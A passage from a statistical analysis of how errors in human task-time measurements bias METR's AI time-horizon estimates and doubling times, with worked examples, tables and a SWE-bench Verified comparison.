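The coefficient of w is now λb / √(1 + b²λV_error), so the curve is flatter than the true one. With b = 0.5, V_error = 0.5 and λ = 0.95, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

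The 50% crossing also moves. The probability is one half when log h − μ equals λ(w − μ), and the value of w that satisfies this is the recorded log horizon:

log h recorded − μ = (log h true − μ) / λ

This displacement formula matches the spring example, with the suite's mean log time in place of the average weight. Random error makes a horizon look longer than it is if its log is above that mean, and shorter if its log is below.

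METR fits a logistic curve. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that the bias in a logistic curve's slope has no exact formula. λ is a good approximation when the error is small or the curve is not too steep. Shklyar (2015), in *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error*, shows that averaging a logistic curve over normal errors leaves it symmetric about one half. If log times are normally distributed, the averaged success rate therefore passes 50% exactly where the displacement formula puts it. The averaged curve is not quite logistic, so METR's fit may cross 50% at a slightly different place.

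Adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce either bias. It makes the fitted curve more precise, but the curve is still too flat. More baselines per task would help, because they would reduce V_error.

The derivation also assumes that, among tasks with the same true time, the error in the measured time is unrelated to whether an AI system passes. Unclear instructions could break this assumption by both slowing a contractor down and causing the AI system to fail. The tasks with overestimated times would then be unusually hard for AI, which would offset some of the flattening. Carroll and Ruppert warn that nobody can test the assumption without data on the true values.

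### Why a flatter curve means a steeper trend

Stretching the log-time axis by 1/λ flattens the success curve, where log task time is on the horizontal axis, and steepens the trend in horizons against release dates, where it is on the vertical axis. If λ is the same for every system, each estimated log horizon is the true log horizon divided by λ, plus a constant. The slope of the trend is then too steep by a factor of 1/λ, so the estimated doubling time is only λ times the true one.

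The covariance rule for horizon errors gives the same result. The error in a log horizon is (1/λ − 1) × (log h_true − μ), which rises with the horizon. Newer systems have longer horizons, so the error rises with release date too.

In an illustrative suite centred on 10 minutes, the true log times have a standard deviation of 3 and the errors have a variance of 0.5, so λ is 9/9.5 = 0.95. A true horizon of 8 hours (480 minutes) is log 48 = 3.87 above the centre. Dividing by λ gives 4.09, so the estimated horizon is 10 × e^4.09, or about 595 minutes (9.9 hours). The next table repeats this calculation for other horizons and for a suite with half the spread.

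| True 50% horizon | Recorded, spread 3 (λ = 0.95) | Recorded, spread 1.5 (λ = 0.82) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 53 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 9.9 hours | 18.9 hours |
| **Doubling time, if truly 200 days** | **189 days** | **164 days** |

The centre of the suite, μ, determines which systems look too strong and which look too weak. It does not affect the doubling time, because moving μ shifts all the recorded log horizons by the same amount.

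A λ of 0.95 would have a modest effect on METR's headline result. If that value applied to the whole trend from 2019 to 2025, the published doubling time of 207 days would mean a true one of just under 220 days, well inside the interval of 166 to 240 days. The longest individual horizons would be distorted more, because they lie furthest from the centre.

### Why a narrow range of task lengths makes it worse

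λ depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between tasks. If tasks range from seconds to days, a time that is wrong by a factor of two hardly changes their order. If they all take between one and four hours, the same error can put a short task among the long ones.

For the same reason, a λ measured on one set of data may be wrong for another. Carroll and Ruppert compare two nutrition studies that used the same food questionnaire, one with nurses around Boston and the other with a national sample. The variance of the differences between answers, which reflects only error, was almost the same in both (47 and 45). The variance of the sums, which also reflects real differences in diet, was 152 for the nurses and 296 for the national sample. If each person answered twice, λ is about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample.

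A rough calculation for TH1.1 gives values close to the two in the table above. Recorded times range from one second to 30 hours, a factor of 108,000, or 11.6 in natural logs. If that range covers four standard deviations, the standard deviation is 2.9. If the SWAA times are exact and each measured task has two baselines, the error sizes given earlier imply an average error variance of about 0.45, which gives a λ of 0.95. Without the SWAA tasks, the range starts at one minute, the standard deviation falls to 1.9 and the average error variance rises to 0.63, which gives a λ of 0.82.

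For strong systems, the lower value is the better guide. The SWAA tasks widen the range of task times but provide little information about errors in the long tasks. A task recorded at 16 hours might really take five hours, but not five seconds. Assuming a normal distribution obscures this because it treats two separate clusters of tasks as one wide bell curve. METR also reports that dropping SWAA changes the horizons by less than 10%, which suggests that those tasks have little effect on where the success curves of recent systems cross 50%.

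The difference is large for a system such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose recorded horizon is about 12 hours. Without SWAA, the middle of the range on a log scale is about 42 minutes, and with λ = 0.82 the displacement formula gives a true horizon of about 7 hours (METR's own noise correction, which uses a different method, gives 7 hours 38 minutes). With λ = 0.95 and a centre of 10 minutes, the formula gives 9.6 hours. The 7-hour and 9.6-hour figures rely on a guessed centre and spread, so they aren't real estimates of the system's ability, but they show how much the result depends on which tasks are included.

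### Why the longest recorded times are probably too long

A task can have one of the longest recorded times because it really is very long, or because it is fairly long and someone overestimated it. Most suites have more fairly long tasks than very long ones, so overestimates make up a large share of the longest recorded times.

Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that truly take 8 hours, 20 that take 16 hours, and none longer. In each group, half the recorded times are right, a quarter are half the true time, and a quarter are double. Ten of the 16-hour tasks and ten of the 8-hour tasks are then recorded as 16 hours, and the true times of these 20 tasks have a geometric mean of 11.3 hours. Another five tasks are recorded as 32 hours, but all of them truly take 16.

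If the suite also has eight tasks that truly take 32 hours, two of them are recorded at 16 hours, which raises the geometric mean true time of the tasks recorded there to 12.4 hours. With 40 such tasks, ten would be recorded at 16 hours, balancing the ten that move up from 8 hours, and the recorded time would be right on average. The overestimates at the top of a suite are therefore worst when longer tasks are missing, because no underestimated tasks balance them.

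METR's suite has this problem. None of the TH1.1 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates. By the first step of the derivation, a task recorded at 16 hours in the illustrative suite has a typical true time of 12.6 hours if the suite has a spread of 3, and 7 hours if it has a spread of 1.5.

Errors that don't follow a normal distribution could make this worse. Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's baselines in a forum comment, found that the differences between people on the same task had heavy tails, with an excess kurtosis of 8.2 (a normal distribution has zero). They were also skewed towards times that are too long. With heavy tails, very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, so an extreme recorded time is more likely to come from one.

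Leaving out failed attempts, as METR does, works in the opposite direction and probably makes long tasks look shorter.

A shortage of long tasks also makes the horizon more sensitive to flattening. If a system's horizon is near the end of the suite, the suite has few tasks that the system mostly fails, so the fit relies on shorter tasks to find the 50% crossing. Suppose these tasks fix the 80% point at two hours. The curve then reaches 50% at 10.8 hours if b is 0.5, and at 13 hours if b is 0.45. Making the curve 10% flatter lengthens the horizon by a fifth, and the suite has too few longer tasks to correct this.

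### Why the 80% horizon is usually too short

At the 50% point, task times that are too long and too short have equal effects on the success rate. At the 80% point they don't, because the curve bends. A system that succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points when a task is shorter than it looks, but can lose much more when the task is longer.

A system with a true horizon of two hours and b = 0.5 has an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes. If half the tasks recorded at 22 minutes really take a third of that time and half take three times as long, the system succeeds on 92% of the short ones and 62% of the long ones, for an average of 77%. Its success rate reaches 80% only at shorter recorded times, so the recorded 80% horizon is less than 22 minutes. METR expects its 80% horizons to be too short for the same reason, which is that underestimated long tasks lower the success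 rate more than overestimated short ones raise it.

The displacement from the centre of the suite acts at the same time, and for strong systems it pushes the 80% horizon up. Setting the success probability in the full formula to 0.8 gives the combined result:

log 80% horizon recorded = μ + (log h − μ − 0.84 × √(1/b² + λV_error)) / λ

The table uses the suite centred on 10 minutes, with λ = 0.95, V_error = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

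| True 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Recorded 80% horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.5 minutes | −18% |
| 30 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 4.9 minutes | −13% |
| 2 hours | 22 minutes | 21 minutes | −6% |
| 8 hours | 89 minutes | 91 minutes | +2% |

In this suite, the 80% horizon is too short for every system with a true 50% horizon below about 340 minutes. Above that, the displacement of the curve outweighs its flattening, and the 80% horizon is too long. A narrower suite would lower this threshold, so the algebra shows only that the 80% horizon is usually too short. The doubling time is too short by the same factor λ for the 80% horizons as for the 50% horizons, because the error rises steadily with the horizon.

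Another feature of METR's fit lowers the 80% horizons of strong systems. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, and maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.8, the predicted success rate on a five-minute task is 98%. A failure there lowers the log-likelihood by 4.0, compared with 1.6 for a failure where the predicted rate was 80%. If a long task is mistakenly recorded as taking five minutes, failures on it can flatten the whole curve.

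METR tested how much failures on short tasks matter by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although better results should not make a system look weaker. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The success curve had become steeper, which brought the two horizons closer together. The failures METR removed need not come from timing errors, because AI systems sometimes fail easy tasks for other reasons. But a failed long task that was mistimed as short has the same effect on the fit. METR found a large drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

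### When the true time scatters around the recorded time

So far, the recorded time has been the true time plus noise, which statisticians call *classical error*. In *Berkson error*, the true value is the recorded value plus noise. This happens when someone assigns the same value to a whole group. If staff give 20 similar tasks a time of four hours, the tasks' true times will differ, but the logs of those times may well average to the log of four hours.

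Berkson error makes the slope of a fitted straight line less precise but doesn't flatten the line. Suppose a factory stamps two weights "1 kg" and two "3 kg", but they really weigh 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 kg. The first pair stretches the spring by 1 cm on average and the second pair by 3 cm. If we plot stretch against stamped weight, the points scatter around a line with a slope of exactly 1 cm per kilogram, the same slope the true weights would give.

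A success curve does get flatter, because it bends. If x = w + e and e is independent of w, the probit curve becomes

p = Φ( b × (log h − w) / √(1 + b²V_error) )

The probability is still one half when w = log h, so the 50% horizon is correct. Schafer, Stefanski and Tosteson, in *A Measurement Error Model for Binary and Ordinal Regression*, derive this kind of flattening in a study of indoor air pollution and wheezing in children. They predicted each child's exposure to nitrogen dioxide from monitors in the kitchen and bedroom, so the true exposures scattered around the predictions. The error shrinks all the coefficients of the probit model by the same factor. This leaves the ratio of the constant to the slope unchanged, so the point where the probability is one half does not move.

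The 80% horizon is still too short. With b = 0.5 and V_error = 0.5, the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.47, and a system with an 8-hour 50% horizon has a recorded 80% horizon of 81 minutes instead of 89. The error shortens the 80% horizon by 10% for every system with the same b, so neither doubling time changes.

*Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) describes the coefficients of logistic curves as only approximately correct under Berkson error, even with unlimited data. However, the averaged success rate still crosses 50% at the true horizon because of the symmetry that Shklyar shows.

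Classical error makes the recorded times more spread out than the true times, while Berkson error makes them less spread out. A suite with only Berkson error therefore has no excess of overestimates among its longest tasks. For example, if staff assign 16 hours to a group of tasks that average 16 hours, the recorded time is right on average for the group.

### Baselines, estimates and fixed times

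Carroll and Ruppert say that error is usually classical when someone measures each item directly and could repeat the measurement, and Berkson when someone assigns each item a nominal value. They add that real data often mix the two. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a mixture much like METR's in research on radon. Researchers measured some people's exposure directly, with classical error, and gave everyone else the average for their area, which produces Berkson error.

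| Recorded time | How METR gets it | Closest type | Effect on a strong system's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Timed attempts at the task itself | Classical | Too long |
| Estimate from the details of one task | Separate judgement, with its own error | Mostly classical | Too long |
| Estimate from similar tasks | Shared or typical value | Mostly Berkson | Little or none |
| RE-Bench | Eight hours for every task | Berkson | Little or none, if eight hours is right on average |

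Baselines are the clearest case. Another contractor could always attempt the same task, and the result would vary around the same true time.

Researcher estimates are harder to classify. An expert who works through a task step by step and gets some steps wrong produces something like classical error. An expert who is unsure and falls back on the typical time for that kind of task produces something closer to Berkson error, because the expert has already allowed for their uncertainty. METR's estimates probably contain both kinds of error, but METR treats all of it as classical in its noise model.

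This choice matters most for long tasks, because most of them have only estimates. In the illustrative suite with a spread of 3, an estimate with METR's error of 1.05 log units has a λ of 9/(9 + 1.10) = 0.89. A task with an estimate of 16 hours then has a typical true time of 9.7 hours if the error is classical, and 16 hours if it is Berkson. We can't tell which is right from the figure of 1.05, because it measures only the size of the gap between estimates and baselines.

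METR could find out which kind of error its estimates have by fitting a line to log baseline times against log estimates for the tasks it used to calculate that figure. The slope should be 1 if the error is Berkson and λ if it is classical, where λ is about 0.72 for tasks with a true spread of 1.7. Noise in the baselines wouldn't bias the slope, since they are on the vertical axis. With 50 tasks the standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish the two slopes. The main obstacle is that the comparison leaves out tasks nobody completed, which could itself lower the slope.

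The RE-Bench times are nominal values, so their errors look like Berkson error. Each pass mark is based on only a few participants, so some marks will be too high and others too low, and the true times needed to reach them will scatter around eight hours. Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) study a similar case in *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression*, where every worker in an occupation is assigned the same exposure to electromagnetic fields. They find that the best single value for a group is the geometric mean if exposures are log-normal and the arithmetic mean if they are gamma-distributed. If task times are roughly log-normal, then eight hours is the best single value only if it is the geometric mean of the true times. With five tasks, even that would hold only approximately, and an error shared by all the pass marks would not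 average out.

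## When the error changes with task length

A length-dependent bias changes the times of short and long tasks by different factors, so it can change the doubling time even without random error. If recorded times were correct for one-minute tasks but double the true times for eight-hour tasks, growth from a one-minute horizon to an eight-hour one would count as 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, making progress look faster than it is.

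### A steady stretch of the scale

The simplest case is a power law:

recorded time = k × (true time)^(1 + γ)

The constant k is a uniform bias, and γ sets how fast the error grows with task length. If γ is positive, long tasks look too long compared with short ones. With γ = 0.1 and one-minute tasks timed correctly, a one-hour task is recorded as 90 minutes and an eight-hour task as 14.8 hours.

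Write r for the recorded time and t for the true time. Taking logs and solving for log t gives

log t = (log r − log k) / (1 + γ)

Putting this into METR's formula for the success curve gives

β × (log h − log t) = β/(1 + γ) × (log h_r − log r), where log h_r = log k + (1 + γ) × log h

The right-hand side is METR's original formula with a new horizon, h_r, and a flatter slope, β/(1 + γ). Every task keeps the same success probability, so by the same argument as for uniform bias, rewriting the best fit to the true times in this way gives the best fit to the recorded times.

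As a uniform bias, k has no effect on the slope of the trend. The factor 1 + γ stretches the log horizons, so the trend is too steep by that factor and

recorded doubling time = true doubling time / (1 + γ)

With γ = 0.1, the four invented systems with true horizons of 10, 16, 50 and 80 minutes have recorded horizons of 12.6, 21, 74 and 124 minutes. Their doubling time falls from 188 days to 171.

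The AI results can't reveal this error, because the true and recorded times fit them equally well. Comparing the 50% and 80% trends doesn't help either, since the error shortens both doubling times by the same factor. The only visible change is a wider gap between the two horizons, but nobody knows in advance how wide that gap should be. For a system with β = 0.8, the 50% horizon is 5.7 times the 80% horizon on true times and 6.7 times on recorded ones.

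### When the stretch varies along the scale

Real errors are unlikely to follow one power law from seconds to days. More generally, log r can be any smooth rising function of log t. The slope of that function at a given task length shows how much a small increase in log true time adds to log recorded time. Call this the *local slope*, s. For systems with horizons near that length,

recorded doubling time ≈ true doubling time / s

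A power law has s = 1 + γ everywhere, and a uniform bias has s = 1.

For growth over a longer stretch, it is easier to count doublings. If recorded times are too long by a factor of c₁ at the first horizon and c₂ at the second, then

recorded doublings = true doublings + log₂(c₂/c₁)

Only the change in the error factor matters. An error that starts at fivefold and ends at fivefold adds nothing.

In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR argues that an error that varies with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the task lengths span roughly a factor of 10,000. The formula supports this for the long-run trend. Growth by a factor of 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings. If recorded times are right at the bottom of that range and twice too long at the top, the recorded growth is 14.3 doublings. A recorded doubling time of 207 days would then mean a true one of 207 × 14.3/13.3,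 or about 223 days. The error would have to grow more than fourfold across the range to push the true doubling time past 240 days, the upper end of METR's interval.

The error affects the trend less over a wide range because it is spread over many doublings. If the same twofold error builds up over a tenfold range, 3.3 doublings look like 4.3, and the doubling time looks 23% too short. Trends estimated from short recent windows are therefore affected much more.

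The local-slope formula is approximate because a bent scale changes the shape of the success curve. The true probability of success still crosses 50% at the distorted horizon, but METR fits a logistic curve to data that no longer follow one, and the fitted curve can cross 50% at a different task length.

In Nguyen and Fithian's flexible model of the TH1.1 data, the difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability should move a system's horizon quickly through that range. The flexible model's horizons do move quickly there, but METR's don't. After rescaling, METR's horizons almost exactly match the systems' estimated abilities, with an R² of 0.996. METR's logistic fit uses every task, including the many outside the flat stretch, so the flat stretch has little effect on it. The local-slope formula should therefore work best for errors that build up gradually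 over a wide range of task lengths, and overstate the effect of errors confined to a narrow one.

Nguyen and Fithian's curve can't show whether the bend comes from errors in the human times, because a group of mistimed tasks would look the same as a group whose times are accurate but a poor guide to how hard the tasks are for AI.

Four features of METR's timings could distort the scale.

| Feature | Likely error in recorded times | Effect on the recorded doubling time |
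|---|---|---|
| Fixed time for instructions and submission | Short HCAST tasks too long | Too long, mostly for horizons under an hour |
| A different timer for SWAA | Upward step at about one minute | Too short across the step |
| Only successful attempts count | Long tasks too short | Too long, mostly for horizons of several hours |
| Estimates for the longest tasks | Too long or too short | Too short or too long |

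### The fixed cost of starting a task

METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines. Kwa and colleagues report that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Some of this time may belong in the true time, since anyone doing a real job has to read the request first. Learning how METR's test environment accepts answers does not. If the unwanted part is a fixed number of minutes, c, then the recorded time is t + c and the local slope is

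s = t / (t + c)

This is always below one, so a fixed overhead makes progress look slower than it is. The next table uses an overhead of three minutes and a true doubling time of 200 days.

| True time | Recorded time | Local slope | Recorded doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.50 | 400 days |
| 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 260 days |
| 1 hour | 63 minutes | 0.95 | 210 days |
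| 8 hours | 8 hours 3 minutes | 0.99 | 201 days |

If every measured task time includes an extra three minutes, a horizon that truly grows from 3 to 60 minutes, a factor of 20, appears to grow from 6 to 63 minutes, a factor of 10.5. The horizon then appears to double 3.4 times instead of 4.3, so the doubling time looks 27% longer than it is. With an extra five minutes, it looks 43% longer.

The distortion fades as horizons lengthen, so a steady trend would seem to speed up. In the table, the recorded doubling time falls from 400 days to 201 while the true one stays the same. METR's fit would also show a fall, but a smaller one, because the logistic curve smooths over local bends.

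Nguyen and Fithian's curve is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Adding a fixed amount of time to every task moves the short tasks closer together on a log scale of recorded time. If difficulty for AI rises steadily with the log of true time, it should then rise unusually steeply across the short tasks on the recorded scale. But it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so either the fixed amount is small or a stronger effect offsets it.

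In the same recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed, such as how to forward a network port. If that share is the same for short and long HCAST tasks, it inflates all their recorded times by a factor of at least 1.33. A doubling time measured only on HCAST would stay the same, because multiplying every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow.

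### Two timers, either side of one minute

SWAA task times don't include this overhead. The timer starts after a person has read the general instructions and stops when they choose a response, so it measures only the time they take to read and answer the question. Kwa and colleagues built a separate web app for this because their usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much for a task that takes less than two seconds. They also designed each task as a single step, so that people wouldn't need time to gather context.

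This choice makes sense for SWAA, but it puts two definitions of human time on one axis. HCAST times include time spent on context and instructions and SWAA times don't, so the scale jumps upward near one minute, where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin. A system whose horizon crosses that point seems to improve more than it did.

If the extra HCAST time is a fixed three minutes, the errors on either side of the step nearly cancel. Take systems with true horizons of 2 seconds, 3 minutes and 60 minutes, counting time as the SWAA timer does:

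- from the first system to the second, 6.5 true doublings look like 7.5, so doubling looks 13% too fast
- from the second to the third, 4.3 true doublings look like 3.4, so doubling looks 27% too slow
- over the whole range, 10.8 true doublings look like 10.9, an error of under 1%

The long-run doubling time is almost right, although the pace within each half is wrong.

A proportional difference doesn't shrink as tasks get longer. If people spend a quarter of their time looking things up on HCAST tasks of every length and none on SWAA tasks, HCAST times are too long by a factor of 1.33 compared with SWAA times. This adds 0.4 doublings between GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds and o3's of 110 minutes. Correcting for it would raise the doubling time from the recorded 207 days to about 215.

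Kwa and colleagues point out that success rates change abruptly between the two groups. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA tasks and 1% of HCAST tasks. The way the tasks were timed is unlikely to have caused this drop, because removing context time from the HCAST tasks would bring them closer to SWAA on the time axis and make the drop look steeper. A more likely reason is that SWAA tasks require a single answer, often from a short list, while HCAST tasks require a system to use tools over many steps.

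METR has few tasks near the step, because SWAA tasks mostly take 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST tasks mostly take more than four minutes. Timing a set of one-minute tasks with both methods would measure the step directly.

### Leaving out the people who failed

METR calculates recorded times from successful baselines only. On a long task, the people who finish within the time allowed tend to be the fast ones, so the recorded time is too short.

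The log-normal model of baseline times gives the size of the effect. Suppose everyone would eventually finish a task, the typical person needs eight hours, and everyone stops at eight hours. Half of them succeed. The lower half of a normal distribution averages √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations below the centre. METR (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.78 for log times, so the average log time of those who succeed is 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.62 below the true value, and the recorded time is 8 × e^(−0.62), or 4.3 hours.

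For a task with a typical time of m hours and a limit of L hours, the general formula is

log(recorded time) = log m − 0.78 × φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (log L − log m)/0.78

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of a, which is also the share of people who finish. With an eight-hour limit, this gives:

| Typical true time | Share who finish | Recorded time |
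|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 1.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

The error hardly affects tasks of up to two hours, but it greatly compresses the scale above four hours. Growth from a 4-hour horizon to a 16-hour one is two doublings, but it would appear as only three quarters of a doubling in the recorded times. The doubling time over that range would appear to be 2.6 times its true value.

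METR's real data can't match this calculation closely, because most people who failed did not simply run out of time. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so if time were the only obstacle, their success rate should fall to 50% at around eight hours. But when Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the contractors' results, it crossed 50% at about 1.5 hours. They attribute part of the difference to the payment scheme, which rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to a task that was likely to pay better. Others lacked the right expertise, and some may have got bored or been interrupted.

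The bias depends on which of these reasons dominates. If people fail because of an interruption unrelated to their speed, leaving them out causes no bias. If slow people give up after about an hour and a half, the shrinkage starts at much shorter tasks than the table shows. With L = 1.5, a task that typically takes 90 minutes would have a recorded time of 48 minutes.

One remedy is *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has had the outcome being studied. It uses the time a person spent before failing as a lower bound on the time they needed. For example, suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 6 hours and a third gives up after 8. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(4 × 6) = 4.9 hours. Counting the third person as needing at least 8 hours raises the mean to at least the cube root of 4 × 6 × 8, or 5.8 hours.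 METR accepts that including failures would lengthen its recorded times, but left them out because people often failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI system.

ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of his analysis, so leaving out failed attempts seems to act mostly like a uniform bias in METR's data.

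The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also argues that the horizons are too short, because slower people would have taken even longer if they had been able to finish. It suggests reading the horizons as relative to METR's best engineers rather than its average ones.

Poor motivation could have the opposite effect on the longest tasks, since contractors who don't try hard take longer or fail more often than a committed professional would. A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* works through a case in which well-motivated people do about twice as well on those tasks. It uses a different kind of horizon, which compares an AI system's reliability with that of people. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls to 36 minutes, but the projected date for matching people moves only from early to late 2026.

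### Estimates for the longest tasks

Most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have no baselines, so their errors depend on how well staff guess. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that if staff consistently overestimate or underestimate long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Errors are likely in both directions. Estimates based on similar tasks are too short if slow people dropped out of those tasks' baselines. Estimates based on informal test runs may also be too short, because a colleague who knows how METR builds its tasks may finish sooner than a contractor would. But random error alone makes the longest recorded times too long on average.

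The two directions have unequal effects. For example, a system's true horizon might grow from one hour to eight hours, which is three doublings, while one-hour tasks are timed correctly.

| Eight-hour tasks recorded as | Recorded doublings | Doubling time looks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 50% too long |
| 8 hours | 3 | Correct |
| 16 hours | 4 | 25% too short |

METR already has data that could help show how the error changes with task length. For the tasks with both an estimate and a baseline, it could plot the ratio of the two against length. A steady ratio would suggest a uniform bias, and a rising or falling one would give a rough value for γ. METR has reported how widely the estimates scatter around the baselines, but not whether the gap changes with length. The comparison would leave out tasks that nobody finished, and METR would have to extrapolate the result to tasks longer than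 eight hours.

### A natural experiment on SWE-bench Verified

One of METR's checks shows how far a length-dependent error might move a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose human time estimates come from a different source. They took six AI systems' results on each task from the benchmark's public repository. They replaced each estimated time band with the geometric mean of its two ends, so "1 to 4 hours" became two hours. They treated issues from the same code repository as one task family and fitted success curves as before.

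The resulting doubling time was around 70 days. For 2024 systems on METR's own tasks, it was 143 days.

| System | Released | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | Nov 2023 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | Jun 2024 | 18 min | 5.9 min | 3.1 |
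| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 29 min | 17 min | 1.7 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39 min | 51 min | 0.8 |

The choice of systems doesn't explain the gap. A trend fitted to these six systems' horizons on METR's tasks, using their public release dates, has a doubling time of about 155 days, compared with 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in the time estimates make the trend too steep. In their small check against contractors' times, the assigned times were about eight times too short for the easiest issues and nearly right for the longer ones. Assigned times that are too short for easy tasks shorten the horizons of weak systems, and this steepens the trend because the weaker systems are mostly the older ones. The ratios in the table fit this account. They are 7 to 8 for the two weakest systems, close to the eightfold error in the easiest band, and near 1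 for the strongest.

Between the two bands in that check, the assigned times rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes, or 4.9 doublings, while the contractors' average times rise from 33 to 132 minutes, or 2 doublings. The local slope is therefore about 2.5, and the doubling formula multiplies 70 days by that slope to give roughly 173 days. The timing error could therefore account for the whole gap and a little more. But the 33 minutes is an average of only four widely scattered times, and moving it up or down by one standard error gives a range of 125 to 280 days.

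Timing errors alone don't explain two results in the table. GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same horizon on SWE-bench Verified, but Claude's is twice as long on METR's tasks. If the two benchmarks differed only in how people timed the tasks, systems with similar horizons on one should also have similar horizons on the other. The second result is that o1 has a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, although the check found no band in which the assigned times were too long.

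Several other differences could contribute:

- Software around the models. METR ran its own agent programs, while the public results come from teams that built theirs for this benchmark. If those programs improved during 2024, the later systems gained from it.
- Training data. The issues come from well-known public projects such as Django and Matplotlib, so newer models may have seen more of the fixes in training.
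- A different kind of work. AI systems may simply have improved faster at fixing bugs in existing code than at METR's wider mix of tasks.
- Extrapolation. The shortest assigned time is 3.9 minutes, so the horizons of the two weakest systems lie outside the range of the data. Without these two, the doubling time is still 70 days on SWE-bench Verified but about 113 on METR's tasks, which narrows the gap without closing it.

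The comparison also depends on whose time counts as true. The annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, while METR's contractors started without that knowledge. Learning a codebase takes about the same time whether the fix is large or small, so it increases the time for easy issues by the largest factor.

METR's experiment with its own repository shows this pattern more clearly. Contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes on three issues that took maintainers 5 minutes each, and 113 minutes on one that took a maintainer 20. The ratios vary from about 5 to 18, but the differences are all between 64 and 93 minutes. Four issues are too few to establish a rule, but adding about 80 minutes to the maintainers' times fits them better than multiplying by any constant factor.

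If horizons are meant to measure newcomers' working time, the annotators' times are wrong and the 70-day doubling time is far too short. If they are meant to measure the working time of engineers who already know the code, the contractors' times are wrong, and a trend based on them makes progress look too slow. METR's own tasks need little context, so this problem should affect them less than SWE-bench Verified.

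## Testing a published trend by adding noise, capping times and extrapolating back

METR publishes its data and code, so an analyst can change the task times, refit the horizons and see how much the results change. METR has run several such tests on the horizons. It has not published one for the doubling time, but the same data and code are enough to build one.

### What the bootstrap covers

The natural place to start is the interval METR already reports, which comes from a bootstrap with three levels. One round works like this:

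1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real suite. Some families come up twice or more, and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each drawn task, draw from the system's attempts.
4. Recalculate the family weights, refit the success curve and note the horizon.

After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. METR gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. It gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

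Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks. Redrawing the attempts adds little because a system tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a system's attempts at one task either all passed or all failed, and redrawing from such a set changes nothing.

The recorded times stay fixed throughout. Random timing error still affects the interval somewhat, because one round may draw several tasks with overestimated times and the next may draw several with underestimated ones. This scatter widens the interval but doesn't move its centre to the true value. In the spring example, where the faulty scale halved the fitted slope, weighing 4,000 objects instead of four and bootstrapping them would give a narrow interval around 0.5 cm per kilogram, with the true value of 1 far outside it.

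A shared error doesn't widen the interval. If staff overestimated every long task by half, every round would contain the same overestimate. METR's interval therefore shows how much the result might change if METR wrote new tasks and timed them the same way, not how much it would change if METR had the true times.

### Making the times worse on purpose

A more direct test is to add errors to the task times. Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task time by a random factor based on the observed spread of baseline times, then recalculated the date at which the trend would reach a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times. METR described the effect on the results as minimal in its later note on the limits of time horizons.

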